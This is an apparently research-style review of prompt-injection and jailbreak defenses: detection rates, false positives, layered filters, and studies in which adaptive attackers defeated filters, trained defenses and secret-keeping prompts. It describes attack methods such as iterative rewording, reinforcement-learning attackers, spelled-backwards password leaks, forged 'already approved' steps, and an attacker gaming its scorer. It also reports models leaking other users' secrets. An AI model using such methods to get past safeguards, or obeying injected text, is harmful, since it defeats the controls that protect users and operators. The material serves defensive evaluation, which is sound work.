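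Raising the detection rate from 97.5% to 99% hardly helps, because it adds only one or two real alarms per 100 attacks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% rate at which Meta measured Prompt Guard 2.

The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to loosen the threshold so that the filter flags only the texts it scores as most suspicious. Suppose the looser setting catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Alarms fall from about 10,100 to 1,080, but the filter now misses 20 attacks instead of one. Because customers complain when they are blocked and a missed attack raises no alarm, the team notices the drop in false alarms at once but may never learn about the additional missed attacks.

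Vendors often advise customers to loosen their filters when false positives are high. Google Cloud recommends starting its injection filter at the middle setting, or at the least sensitive one for its Gemini Enterprise product, and moving to the least sensitive if false positives remain high. For the same problem, Microsoft suggests that customers switch Prompt Shields from blocking to annotating, or consider exempting trusted sources from scanning. In September 2026 Google Cloud added rules that let customers exempt specific words and phrases. Amazon's advice, republished in HKU SPACE's *Build safe generative AI applications like a Pro*, is more even-handed, warning that a strict guardrail frustrates customers and a lenient one exposes the application to attack.

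This advice is mostly sensible, since a team that keeps getting complaints may switch the filter off. But each change makes the deployed filter less like the one in the benchmark. A team that needs a false positive rate of 0.01% can't learn from Meta's model card how many attacks Prompt Guard 2 would still catch at that setting.

The names of the settings can also mislead, because the same name can have opposite meanings in different products. "High" is the most lenient setting in Model Armor, where the filter flags content only when it has high confidence, but the strictest in Bedrock Guardrails.

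Longer documents are more likely to trigger false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts and scan every piece. A document of about 10,000 tokens makes 20 pieces. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly flag about 18% of such documents. The real figure is probably lower, because pieces of the same document resemble each other, so false alarms would cluster in certain documents.

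False alarms make up a much smaller share of all alarms where attacks are common. If one request in ten were an attack, the filter with 99% detection and 1% false positives would raise 99,000 real alarms and 9,000 false ones per million requests. A public chatbot that attracts hobbyist jailbreakers may have a far higher share of attacks than an internal tool for summarizing invoices, so a threshold that suits the chatbot can be useless for the internal tool.

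### Several layers

Meta's *Llama Protections* tells developers that no single guardrail prevents all risks and encourages them to combine several. The AgentDojo results support this advice for a fixed set of attacks, since 7.5% succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 alone and 1.7% against the full LlamaFirewall.

How much a second layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

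Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) gives reasons to expect shared blind spots. A guardrail is usually another AI model, so a trick that fools the main model may fool the guardrail too. The guardrail also has to work quickly, so it tends to be smaller and less capable than the model it protects. An attacker may therefore be able to disguise a request in a way that only the main model can decode. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which screen website traffic for known attacks and are at best a safety net for software that should itself be secure.

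Meta argues nearly the opposite in the model card for the first Prompt Guard, saying that the elaborate prompts that get past a model's safety training tend to be easier to detect. Both companies may be right about different attacks, since a long, famous role-play script is easier to spot than a short false note about company policy.

Extra filters also add false alarms. At its reported false-positive rate of 2.5%, AlignmentCheck would wrongly flag about 25,000 of the million requests, although the first filter would also have wrongly flagged some of these.

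The case for layers is much stronger when some of them are not filters. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) separates probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Prompt Shields is probabilistic, as is Spotlighting, which Microsoft offers alongside it in a version that encodes documents instead of delimiting them. Permissions and blocks written in ordinary code are deterministic. After outside researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could leak a user's data through an image link, Microsoft blocked that route in code. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

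Microsoft writes that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". This is a better reason for confidence than any detection rate, but it applies to leaks and unauthorized actions, not to an injection that inflates a CV's score. A company that adds Prompt Shields to its own application gets only the filter, and still has to set up the permissions and approval steps that limit the harm from a missed injection.

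### Coverage of the OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes a list of the ten most critical security risks for applications built on language models. The first entry, prompt injection, includes jailbreaks. Microsoft cites this ranking in its marketing as a reason to use Prompt Shields, and Sobolik and George match guardrails to four of the ten risks. AppSec Santa, another product directory, says that CrowdStrike's 99% figure "maps directly" to the prompt-injection entry.

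The list helps a team check that it hasn't forgotten a whole type of risk, but having a control for each entry doesn't mean the controls work. Maiorano (2026) shows how large that difference can be in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat*. He built small imitation chatbots with different defenses and attacked them with 17 fixed probes covering five of the ten risks. One chatbot's only defense was a filter with eight patterns for well-known attack phrases. That filter alone removed every finding of jailbreaking and of system-prompt leakage, where a chatbot reveals its developer's instructions.

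Maiorano then had a language model reword each of a larger set of 60 attack templates five times, keeping the intent but avoiding the original trigger words. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 for leaked instructions. Limits on the number and size of requests blocked as many attacks as before, because rewording a request doesn't make it smaller or less frequent. The model got no feedback from the filter, so an attacker who revised each attempt based on that feedback would presumably have done better.

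The experiment was tiny and mostly tested stub programs, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial filters. Maiorano left out the other five risks on the OWASP list, which include poisoned training data and misinformation, because this kind of test can't assess them. A filter that checks prompts and responses can't fix the software supply chain either, so a guardrail vendor's "OWASP coverage" will usually mean only part of the list.

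Audits can have the same weakness. Prowler's *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes an automated check that the filter is set to its highest strength, which catches careless configuration but doesn't test how well the filter works. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers who use certain interfaces must tag the text that came from the user, and without those tags the service doesn't filter prompt attacks. An application without the tags could apparently pass Prowler's check despite having no prompt attack filtering.

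### Repeated attempts and acceptable risk

Even if the first four premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how many times an attacker can try. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.6% for 10 attempts (1 − 0.99^10) and 63% for 100. The model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the filter, but a filter with a 1% miss rate gives much less protection against a persistent attacker than it first seems to.

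Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending a blocked message 100 times is no better than sending it once. But a message that gets through will probably keep working until someone changes the filter. In the extreme case, a filter with 99% detection might always catch 99 out of 100 kinds of attack and always miss the other, so an attacker who found that kind would get through every time.

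An attacker's success rate also rises as they learn. Someone working out which wordings the filter flags might start with a 1% chance of getting through and double it after every ten failures. After 50 attempts, their chance of having succeeded at least once would be about 96%, compared with 39% at a constant 1%. The doubling is invented, and real attackers may learn faster, more slowly or not at all. But the benchmark's 99% applies to a first attempt with an old attack, and every later attempt by a capable person is likely to be better.

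Defenders can also learn from attempted attacks. Meta says Prompt Guard helps identify repeat attackers, whom a service can then ban. The deploying team may have to build this tracking itself, since Model Armor, for example, keeps no history from one message to the next. Bans also do little against attackers who practice elsewhere. Prompt Guard 2 is available to download, so an attacker can try thousands of wordings on a private copy, see each score, and send the live service only the ones that pass.

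The acceptable risk then depends on how much damage a successful attack can do. A shop might tolerate a 63% chance that somebody eventually gets its chatbot to write something rude, but a hospital would not accept the same chance of exposing its patient records. None of the makers' figures includes the number of attempts or the damage from a successful one, and both vary by customer. Microsoft and Google Cloud rightly tell customers to test on their own data, but most of the organizations in IANS's survey had not yet tested their AI systems adversarially.

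## Experiments in which defenses failed against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses with methods they adapted to each one, and got past all 12. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defenses, while most of the new rates were above 90%. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released the study in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Other teams, using weaker attackers or different models, have found smaller increases in attack success. The experiments are strong evidence that static tests make defenses look better than they are, but a poor guide to how often a particular product would fail.

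### The defenses and the attacks

Three of the defenses, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, change only the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. RPO adds wording automatically optimized against known jailbreaks.

Another three defenses train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers uses jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign use prompt injections.

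Four of the defenses are filters: Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, PIGuard, and a detector from the security company Protect AI. Model Armor is proprietary, but the other three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Data Sentinel and MELON depend on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel gives a second model the incoming text and a secret key, and instructs it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary in the second run. If the recruiter's agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction to send it probably came from a CV.

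For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. Against eight of the defenses, they used a search program that kept a pool of past attempts. One language model rewrote some of these attempts, and another graded each result from 1 to 10 based on the target's response.

Against the other four, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. In each session, the attacking model made five attempts in a row and saw the target's output and a score after each one. The researchers ran 32 sessions per test case, updating the attacking model as they went. They also tried a gradient-based attack against RPO.

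Automated attackers can learn to raise their score without succeeding. Against StruQ, where success meant getting the model to print a certain phrase, the attacker learned to score well by repeating a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The researchers checked all the attacks by hand for exploits of flaws in the scoring, so the high success rates are unlikely to be an artifact of this kind.

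### What the automated attacks achieved

The jailbreak defenses failed almost completely on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Circuit Breakers failed every time. StruQ failed in every case tested. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the user's, such as detecting spam when the user had asked whether the messages' tone was positive. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

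The researchers tested the remaining eight defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Meta also used. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and the search program raised it to 96%. Stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the search succeeded in at least 95% of scenarios on three of the four underlying models. The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro show how the defenses compare on a single model:

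| Defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scenarios where the stock attack succeeded | Scenarios where the adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
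| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Even before the attacker adapted, Prompt Guard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of a well-known public attack in this setup. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim that the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81% of attacks on the same benchmark, though the two tests may have used different thresholds, scenarios or attack wordings. Either way, a buyer who ran the public attack on this setup would have had reason to doubt both filters without any adaptive testing.

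PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it installed. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep their limited robustness if tuned to a practical false positive rate.

The MELON experiment gives the clearest measure of how much it helps to keep a defense's design secret. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked, and in 95% once the researchers provided it. Secrecy therefore helped somewhat, but the search succeeded in most scenarios either way.

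The defenses helped more on GPT-5 Mini, the most resistant model. The stock attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. With 80 scenarios, each figure has a margin of error of around ten percentage points, so these three reductions are probably real. The other four defenses made no clear difference. The researchers believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. Their other results make it plausible.

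The paper concludes that defenses reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Meta SecAlign fits this pattern, but PIGuard and MELON don't, because they did best in both the static and adaptive tests on Gemini. The static test greatly underestimated how often these defenses would fail, but it was a reasonable guide to which would fail least.

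### The contest

Nasr and colleagues ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, participants wrote text for an agent to come across while doing a user's task, then watched the agent's reasoning and actions to see whether the attack worked. The organizers disguised the names of the models and didn't tell participants that a defense might be present. Participants beat every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

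The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of the defenses, because it was often higher with a defense than without one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defense and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard, but a filter is unlikely to make an agent that much easier to attack. The scoring rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. Participants may also have spread their effort unevenly across the challenges.

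The participants collectively succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while the search program succeeded on 69% of them. The comparison favors the people, so this gap does not prove that people are much better attackers than programs. Up to about 500 people worked on each combination, and one success by anyone counted, while the program had a single run of at most 800 attempts with no restarts. Only three individuals tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

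Even so, a company that had relied on the program alone would have wrongly counted nearly a third of the combinations as safe.

### Whether adaptation makes the difference

These attacks could have succeeded because the attackers had hundreds of tries, rather than because they adapted to the defenses. Two other studies included comparisons that help distinguish between these explanations.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defenses included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of untrusted text, and training on failed attacks. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and used gradients to find text that would trigger a harmful action. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the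 100 test cases against every defense. Against attacks that were not adapted to the defense, training on failed attacks had cut the success rate on the Vicuna agent from 56% to 12%.

One defense filters out text that reads like gibberish, as strings found with gradients often do. With this filter in place, strings optimized only to control the Vicuna agent succeeded 24% of the time, while strings also optimized to get past the filter succeeded 76% of the time. On the Llama agent, the rates were 22% and 61%. Both attacks used gradients and heavy optimization, so most of the difference comes from fitting the attack to the defense. Similarly, a trained detector flagged 61% of the original injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

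The 50% figure itself has little bearing on current products, because the models tested were small and already old, and customers can't compute a commercial model's gradients. Zhan and colleagues also didn't test combinations of defenses or measure how the defenses affected harmless inputs.

The other comparison uses much stronger models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as reviewing an expense claim or drafting replies to support tickets. The defending models relied only on their training and instructions, with no separate guardrail. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

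In the first round, attackers won 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds, they won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising when the test stopped. In their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues report a slightly higher 15-round range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

The starting point is near zero partly because the designers revised the scenarios to allow attacks that succeed over several rounds. A smaller experiment on three scenarios is more informative. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and others couldn't, but both groups had 15 attempts. Those who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. Extra attempts helped here only if the attacker could learn from them, so multiplying the first-attempt success rate by the number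 of attempts would have missed the danger.

Jain and colleagues also saved attack sequences that had succeeded and replayed them unchanged. They worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against a different one. Static tests typically reuse attacks collected on other models, which is probably one of the main reasons those attacks succeed so rarely.

Some models were much weaker on particular tasks than their averages suggest. Opus revealed a secret left over from another user's session in 9 of 15 contests, while the other models each did so in 1 of 15. Gemini accepted a paper because of forged review scores in 8 of 15 contests, and the other two never did. The pattern held in larger follow-up tests. A company building a coding assistant on Opus would therefore learn little from its 7.9% average.

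### Which limits matter for a deployed product

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, but that is not a good reason to dismiss their results. Most real attackers probably have less, but the search program needed far less than its full allowance. Where it succeeded, the median number of attempts ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defense, and its success rate usually leveled off after 100 to 200. Attacks are also coming to require less skill. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper covering three defenses, including Data Sentinel and MELON, reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code could read a defense's source code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

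A better objection is that a real attacker may not get even 100 attempts at the victim. A job applicant can't ask the recruiter to process a hundred versions of the same CV, but an applicant with access to the same product can practice on it first. The replay results suggest that an attack perfected this way would often, but not always, work again. The objection is stronger for a system that a company built privately, since an outsider has nothing to practice on.

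The researchers also gave the search program each filter's verdict and confidence score. A hosted product can withhold the score, which makes attacks harder. The exact rates are therefore less reliable for products like Model Armor, but not for filters that anyone can download and run. The general claim that the defenses work still fails, because people in the contest succeeded by watching the agent, without any scores.

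In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a more restricted attacker on ten defenses. Their program had no information about which defense was present, and its only feedback was how many times each injection had succeeded. They criticize the attacks by Nasr and colleagues as hard to reproduce because they rely on full access to the system and often on human help. This criticism is fair for the contest, but it somewhat overstates the access of Nasr and colleagues' search program, which worked from the target's responses and didn't use gradients.

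Five of the ten defenses had kept the stock attack's success rate near zero on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but even the restricted adaptive attack raised that rate against four of them. Against PIGuard, it rose from 0% to 28%. Attacks were much more likely to succeed when the user's request left the choice of action open, for example by telling the agent to do whatever a message asked. People often delegate work to agents this way, so a benchmark of precise requests may underestimate the risk to a general-purpose assistant.

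PIGuard's 28% is well below the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defense of its own, reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. On one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defense, averaged across all the defenses tested, rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a second small model, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

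The same model can have very different results in two adaptive tests. The search program broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every AgentDojo scenario, half of them within about 13 attempts. In the contests between models, attackers with up to 15 rounds beat Gemini 2.5 Pro only 16.8% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, scoring rules and attackers. The choice of attacker alone had a large effect in the contests. Opus won 16.8% of the contests in which it attacked and GPT-5.4 won 5.4%, perhaps partly because some models refuse to write attacks.

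A buyer therefore can't use an adaptive success rate from a paper to predict how often attacks will succeed in deployment. Nor can anyone rank two defenses by comparing rates from different studies, or even from different benchmarks in the same study, as Nasr and colleagues warn. Comparing attacks within each study is much more reliable, because the model and the tasks stay the same. In all of these studies, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could adapt.

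Testing defenses one at a time could be a more serious limitation, since companies usually combine them. In AgentDojo, the researchers also tested Meta SecAlign in combination with the prompt defenses, the filters and MELON. The search succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta SecAlign alone, 84% with MELON added, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard, the most effective addition. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) at the research organization FAR.AI reported that conventional attacks succeeded 0% of the time against a layered pipeline they had built, while an attack designed for layers succeeded 71% of the time. Testing defenses individually therefore probably exaggerates the failure rate of a layered product, but that doesn't mean layers solve the problem.

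A bigger weakness of the published rates is the age of the models tested. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 report from Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues say that static attacks stopped working on the leading models in 2025 and that the simpler kinds of adaptive attack have mostly stopped working too. Someone who reran last year's attacks on this year's best models might conclude that prompt injection was nearly solved.

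Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes and compare their best attempts. It succeeded against even the most robust models they tested, which included four versions of Gemini with their external guardrails switched off. Every target was less resistant to more capable attacking models. This suggests that a good result, even in an adaptive test, becomes outdated as attackers get better models.

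Their success rates don't measure how often attacks would cause actual harm. The attacker's goal was to make the agent take a random, usually harmless action that the user hadn't asked for, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task. A model might do that and still refuse to send a stranger the payroll file. The researchers chose harmless goals to test whether models ignore instructions in documents, rather than whether they recognize harmful requests. They also point out that an attacker could combine several innocent-looking actions into a harmful one.

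A failed adaptive attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method that protects agents from injections and describes an attempt to test it with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In most configurations the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. This could have been reported as a success rate of zero against an adaptive attack, but *RAISED* states that a failed run is not evidence of robustness and claims only that the defense resists static attacks.

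For deployed products, the most important limitation is that Nasr and colleagues did not attack defenses that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. They left these out because an injection would be guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. They argue that such defenses suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Because the study excluded them, the failure of all 12 defenses it tested is evidence about prompts, training and detectors, but we can infer little from it about products that also enforce limits outside the model.

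## Experiments in which defenses held or partly held

Some defenses have withstood adaptive attacks, or at least failed far less often than the 12 that Nasr and colleagues broke. The best results come from program code that limits what an agent can do, and from newer training methods that teach a model to ignore injected instructions. Limits in code protect more reliably but often make the agent less useful, while the training methods reduce usefulness only a little but still let some attacks through. Few of these defenses have faced a strong attacker with no stake in the result.

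### Checking answers for known secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could keep three secrets that its developer had put in its instructions: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. The attacker was a program built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model as the chatbot. The program sent 10 prompts per round, kept the five that got the chatbot to leak the most, and rewrote them for the next round. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine configurations, one of which had no defense.

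All five defenses meant to stop the model from leaking failed within 300 rounds when used alone. An input filter that combined banned patterns with a classifier failed at round 39, written security rules at round 49, and delimiters around the user's text at round 84. Ranking instructions by priority held until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt held until round 277. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a test of that length would have made them look much better.

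An output filter written in ordinary program code did hold. It blocked any response that contained text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether they used the filter alone or with the other defenses. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.)

The score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or any seven consecutive words from its instructions. The filter had already blocked responses containing any of these, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would miss a secret that the chatbot encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The attacker was also unlikely to find such leaks, because it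 selected prompts by their scores and every prompt scored zero.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. One level blocked any response containing the password and any message containing the words "password" or "secret". With a general-purpose chatbot, players still got the password in 34% to 57% of sessions, depending on the model. One successful method was to ask for the password spelled backwards. Winners needed about 16 to 22 prompts on average.

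The filter therefore guarantees only that a known piece of text never appears word for word in an answer. That guarantee holds against any attacker, but someone who can decode an answer may still learn the secret. Deep and colleagues did not report how many harmless answers the filter blocked. They also have a commercial interest, since several of them work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools. Their simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt so the model can't reveal them, which requires no product.

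The paper concludes that every defense relying on the model eventually broke, but one of its results is an exception. When all the defenses except the output filter were combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none scored high enough to contain a complete secret. Combining defenses seems to have helped a good deal, at least against leaks the scoring could detect.

### Limiting the agent's actions

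Progent is a defense that uses program code to check an agent's tool use against a set of rules. Before the agent can send an email or transfer money, the code checks the action and its details. For the recruiter, a rule might allow emails only to people who have applied. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the agent reads new material. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

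In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. A stock attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules. It presented the malicious action as a routine, already approved step to get the model to add it to the permitted actions. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

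Progent held, but the attack was weak. The researchers wrote a single template by hand and did not revise it after failures. They suspect that its softer wording made the agent less likely to obey it. All three runs gave similar results, but they used the same tasks and attack, so they don't show that Progent would resist a different attack. The averages also include a group of office tasks on which no attack succeeded, even without a defense.

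The obvious next attack would use only actions the rules already permit. For example, if the recruiter's agent may email any applicant, an injection might get it to send one applicant's details to another. Narisetty and colleagues describe this kind of attack as an open threat but did not test it.

When the agent used Progent in this test, the share of tasks it completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. It completed as many banking tasks as before, but fewer than half as many tasks in the messaging program Slack.

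Narisetty and colleagues did not develop Progent, but they work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own security tools on the same principle. Progent's developers had run their own adaptive attacks using GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. The two teams' results agree, though neither team had much reason to want the approach to fail.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. The first of its two models receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For the recruiter, the program might open each CV, get a score and an email address from it, sort the scores, and invite the five best candidates.

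The second model reads the CVs and supplies the scores and addresses. Red Hat says this model turns free text into fixed formats and has no access to tools. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program line by line, makes all the tool calls. The first model never reads a CV, so an instruction hidden in one can't add a step to the plan.

An injection could still corrupt the data that the plan uses, for instance by supplying a false email address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the original system deals with this by having its interpreter tag every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags and allows or denies the call. One policy might let salary data go only to the human resources department, whatever address a CV contains.

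If CaMeL's tags and policies are right, no injection can make the agent take an action the policies forbid. The guarantee covers only actions. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded attacks that only change what the model writes, such as one that inflates an applicant's score.

The guarantee also depends on labeling sources correctly. If the recruiter pastes a stranger's message into her own request, CaMeL treats the message as trusted. Some information can also leak without any forbidden tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks. In one, the attacker triggers an error that depends on a private value, so whether the program stops reveals something about the value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the plans being written in a restricted form of Python, whose error handling makes it hard to prove where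 information can flow.

CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. Using OpenAI's o3 model, an agent under attack completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it, and used almost three times as much text. Developers also have to rebuild an existing agent to use CaMeL. It has the most difficulty with tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads, such as "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", and asks the user to approve the action in these cases.

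The only outside attack results for CaMeL here come from He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who have a rival defense. In *PIPETTE*, they ran CaMeL on two small models. It cut the average success rate of five stock attacks from 33.3% to 1.7% on one model and from 13.5% to 1.3% on the other. Without attacks, the first model completed 58% of tasks with CaMeL and 62% without it, while the second model's completion rate barely changed. Under attack, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 5 to 7 percentage points.

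He and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks against CaMeL, and Nasr and colleagues had left this kind of defense out of their study. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no one had yet run a standard, independent adaptive test on such systems.

### Training models to ignore injections

Training can also make a model much more resistant, although Meta SecAlign and other trained defenses failed badly against adaptive attacks. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) attribute these failures partly to earlier methods judging each answer as a whole. If a model summarizes a document correctly but then follows an injected instruction to add a sentence, a single score for the answer doesn't identify which words were wrong.

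SecOPD scores each token of the model's answer during training. The model first answers a request that includes a document containing a prompt injection. A frozen copy of the original model then gets the same request without the injection and estimates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Tokens that make sense only because of the injection get low scores, and training makes them less likely.

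Peng and colleagues tested defenses against injected requests with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model against each defense. The attacker had ten tries on each of 1,024 examples. It succeeded on 97.9% of them against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 94.0% with Meta SecAlign's training and 9.0% with SecOPD. The injected requests were harmless, such as adding a sentence about winter. Average scores on seven tests of usefulness did not change.

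SecOPD provides no guarantee, and Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break it. It doesn't address jailbreaks, and it works only if the application marks which text is untrusted.

The released model did worse when He and colleagues attacked it with two search programs that rewrote each injection up to about 250 times. The programs succeeded on 15% and 30% of tasks. These rates are not directly comparable with the 9%, because the attacker now had to make an agent take an action. He and colleagues also used only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks already worked on them against another model. SecOPD still more than halved the success rates of both programs, so it partly held. In their tests, it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 94% to 85%, a larger drop than its developers had found.

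He and colleagues developed their own defense, PIPETTE, from a surprising result about training data. Developers commonly run an automated attacker against an agent, collect the attacks that work, and train the agent to resist them. A more successful attacker should produce a better defense. The researchers compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

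They trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection followed injections in 47.5% of the 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. Across two models and two training methods, the larger collection gave the weaker defense in three of four setups.

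The evidence for this pattern is thin. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) points out that the largest difference was 19 tasks against 11. In the other three setups the difference was one or two tasks, and in one of those it favored the larger collection.

The proposed explanation is more convincing than the count. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns rewards by repeating the trick in new words. An agent trained on thousands of these attacks may therefore learn to resist only a few tricks. To check this, the researchers used a language model to identify the tricks in each collection and measured how well those tricks explained a separate set of attacks. For both programs, the measure stopped improving early in the search. However, nobody has compared the language model's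 judgments with people's.

PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new trick. Its collection on Qwen3-4B was the largest, at 8,299 attacks, and produced the strongest defense with either training method. So a large collection isn't harmful in itself, and seems to help if the attacks differ enough. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the text it just read contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request.

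The table shows the results for the complete system. "Tree search" and "genetic search" are the two programs that kept rewriting their injections:

| Model | Defense | Tree search succeeded | Genetic search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 94% |
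| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 85% |
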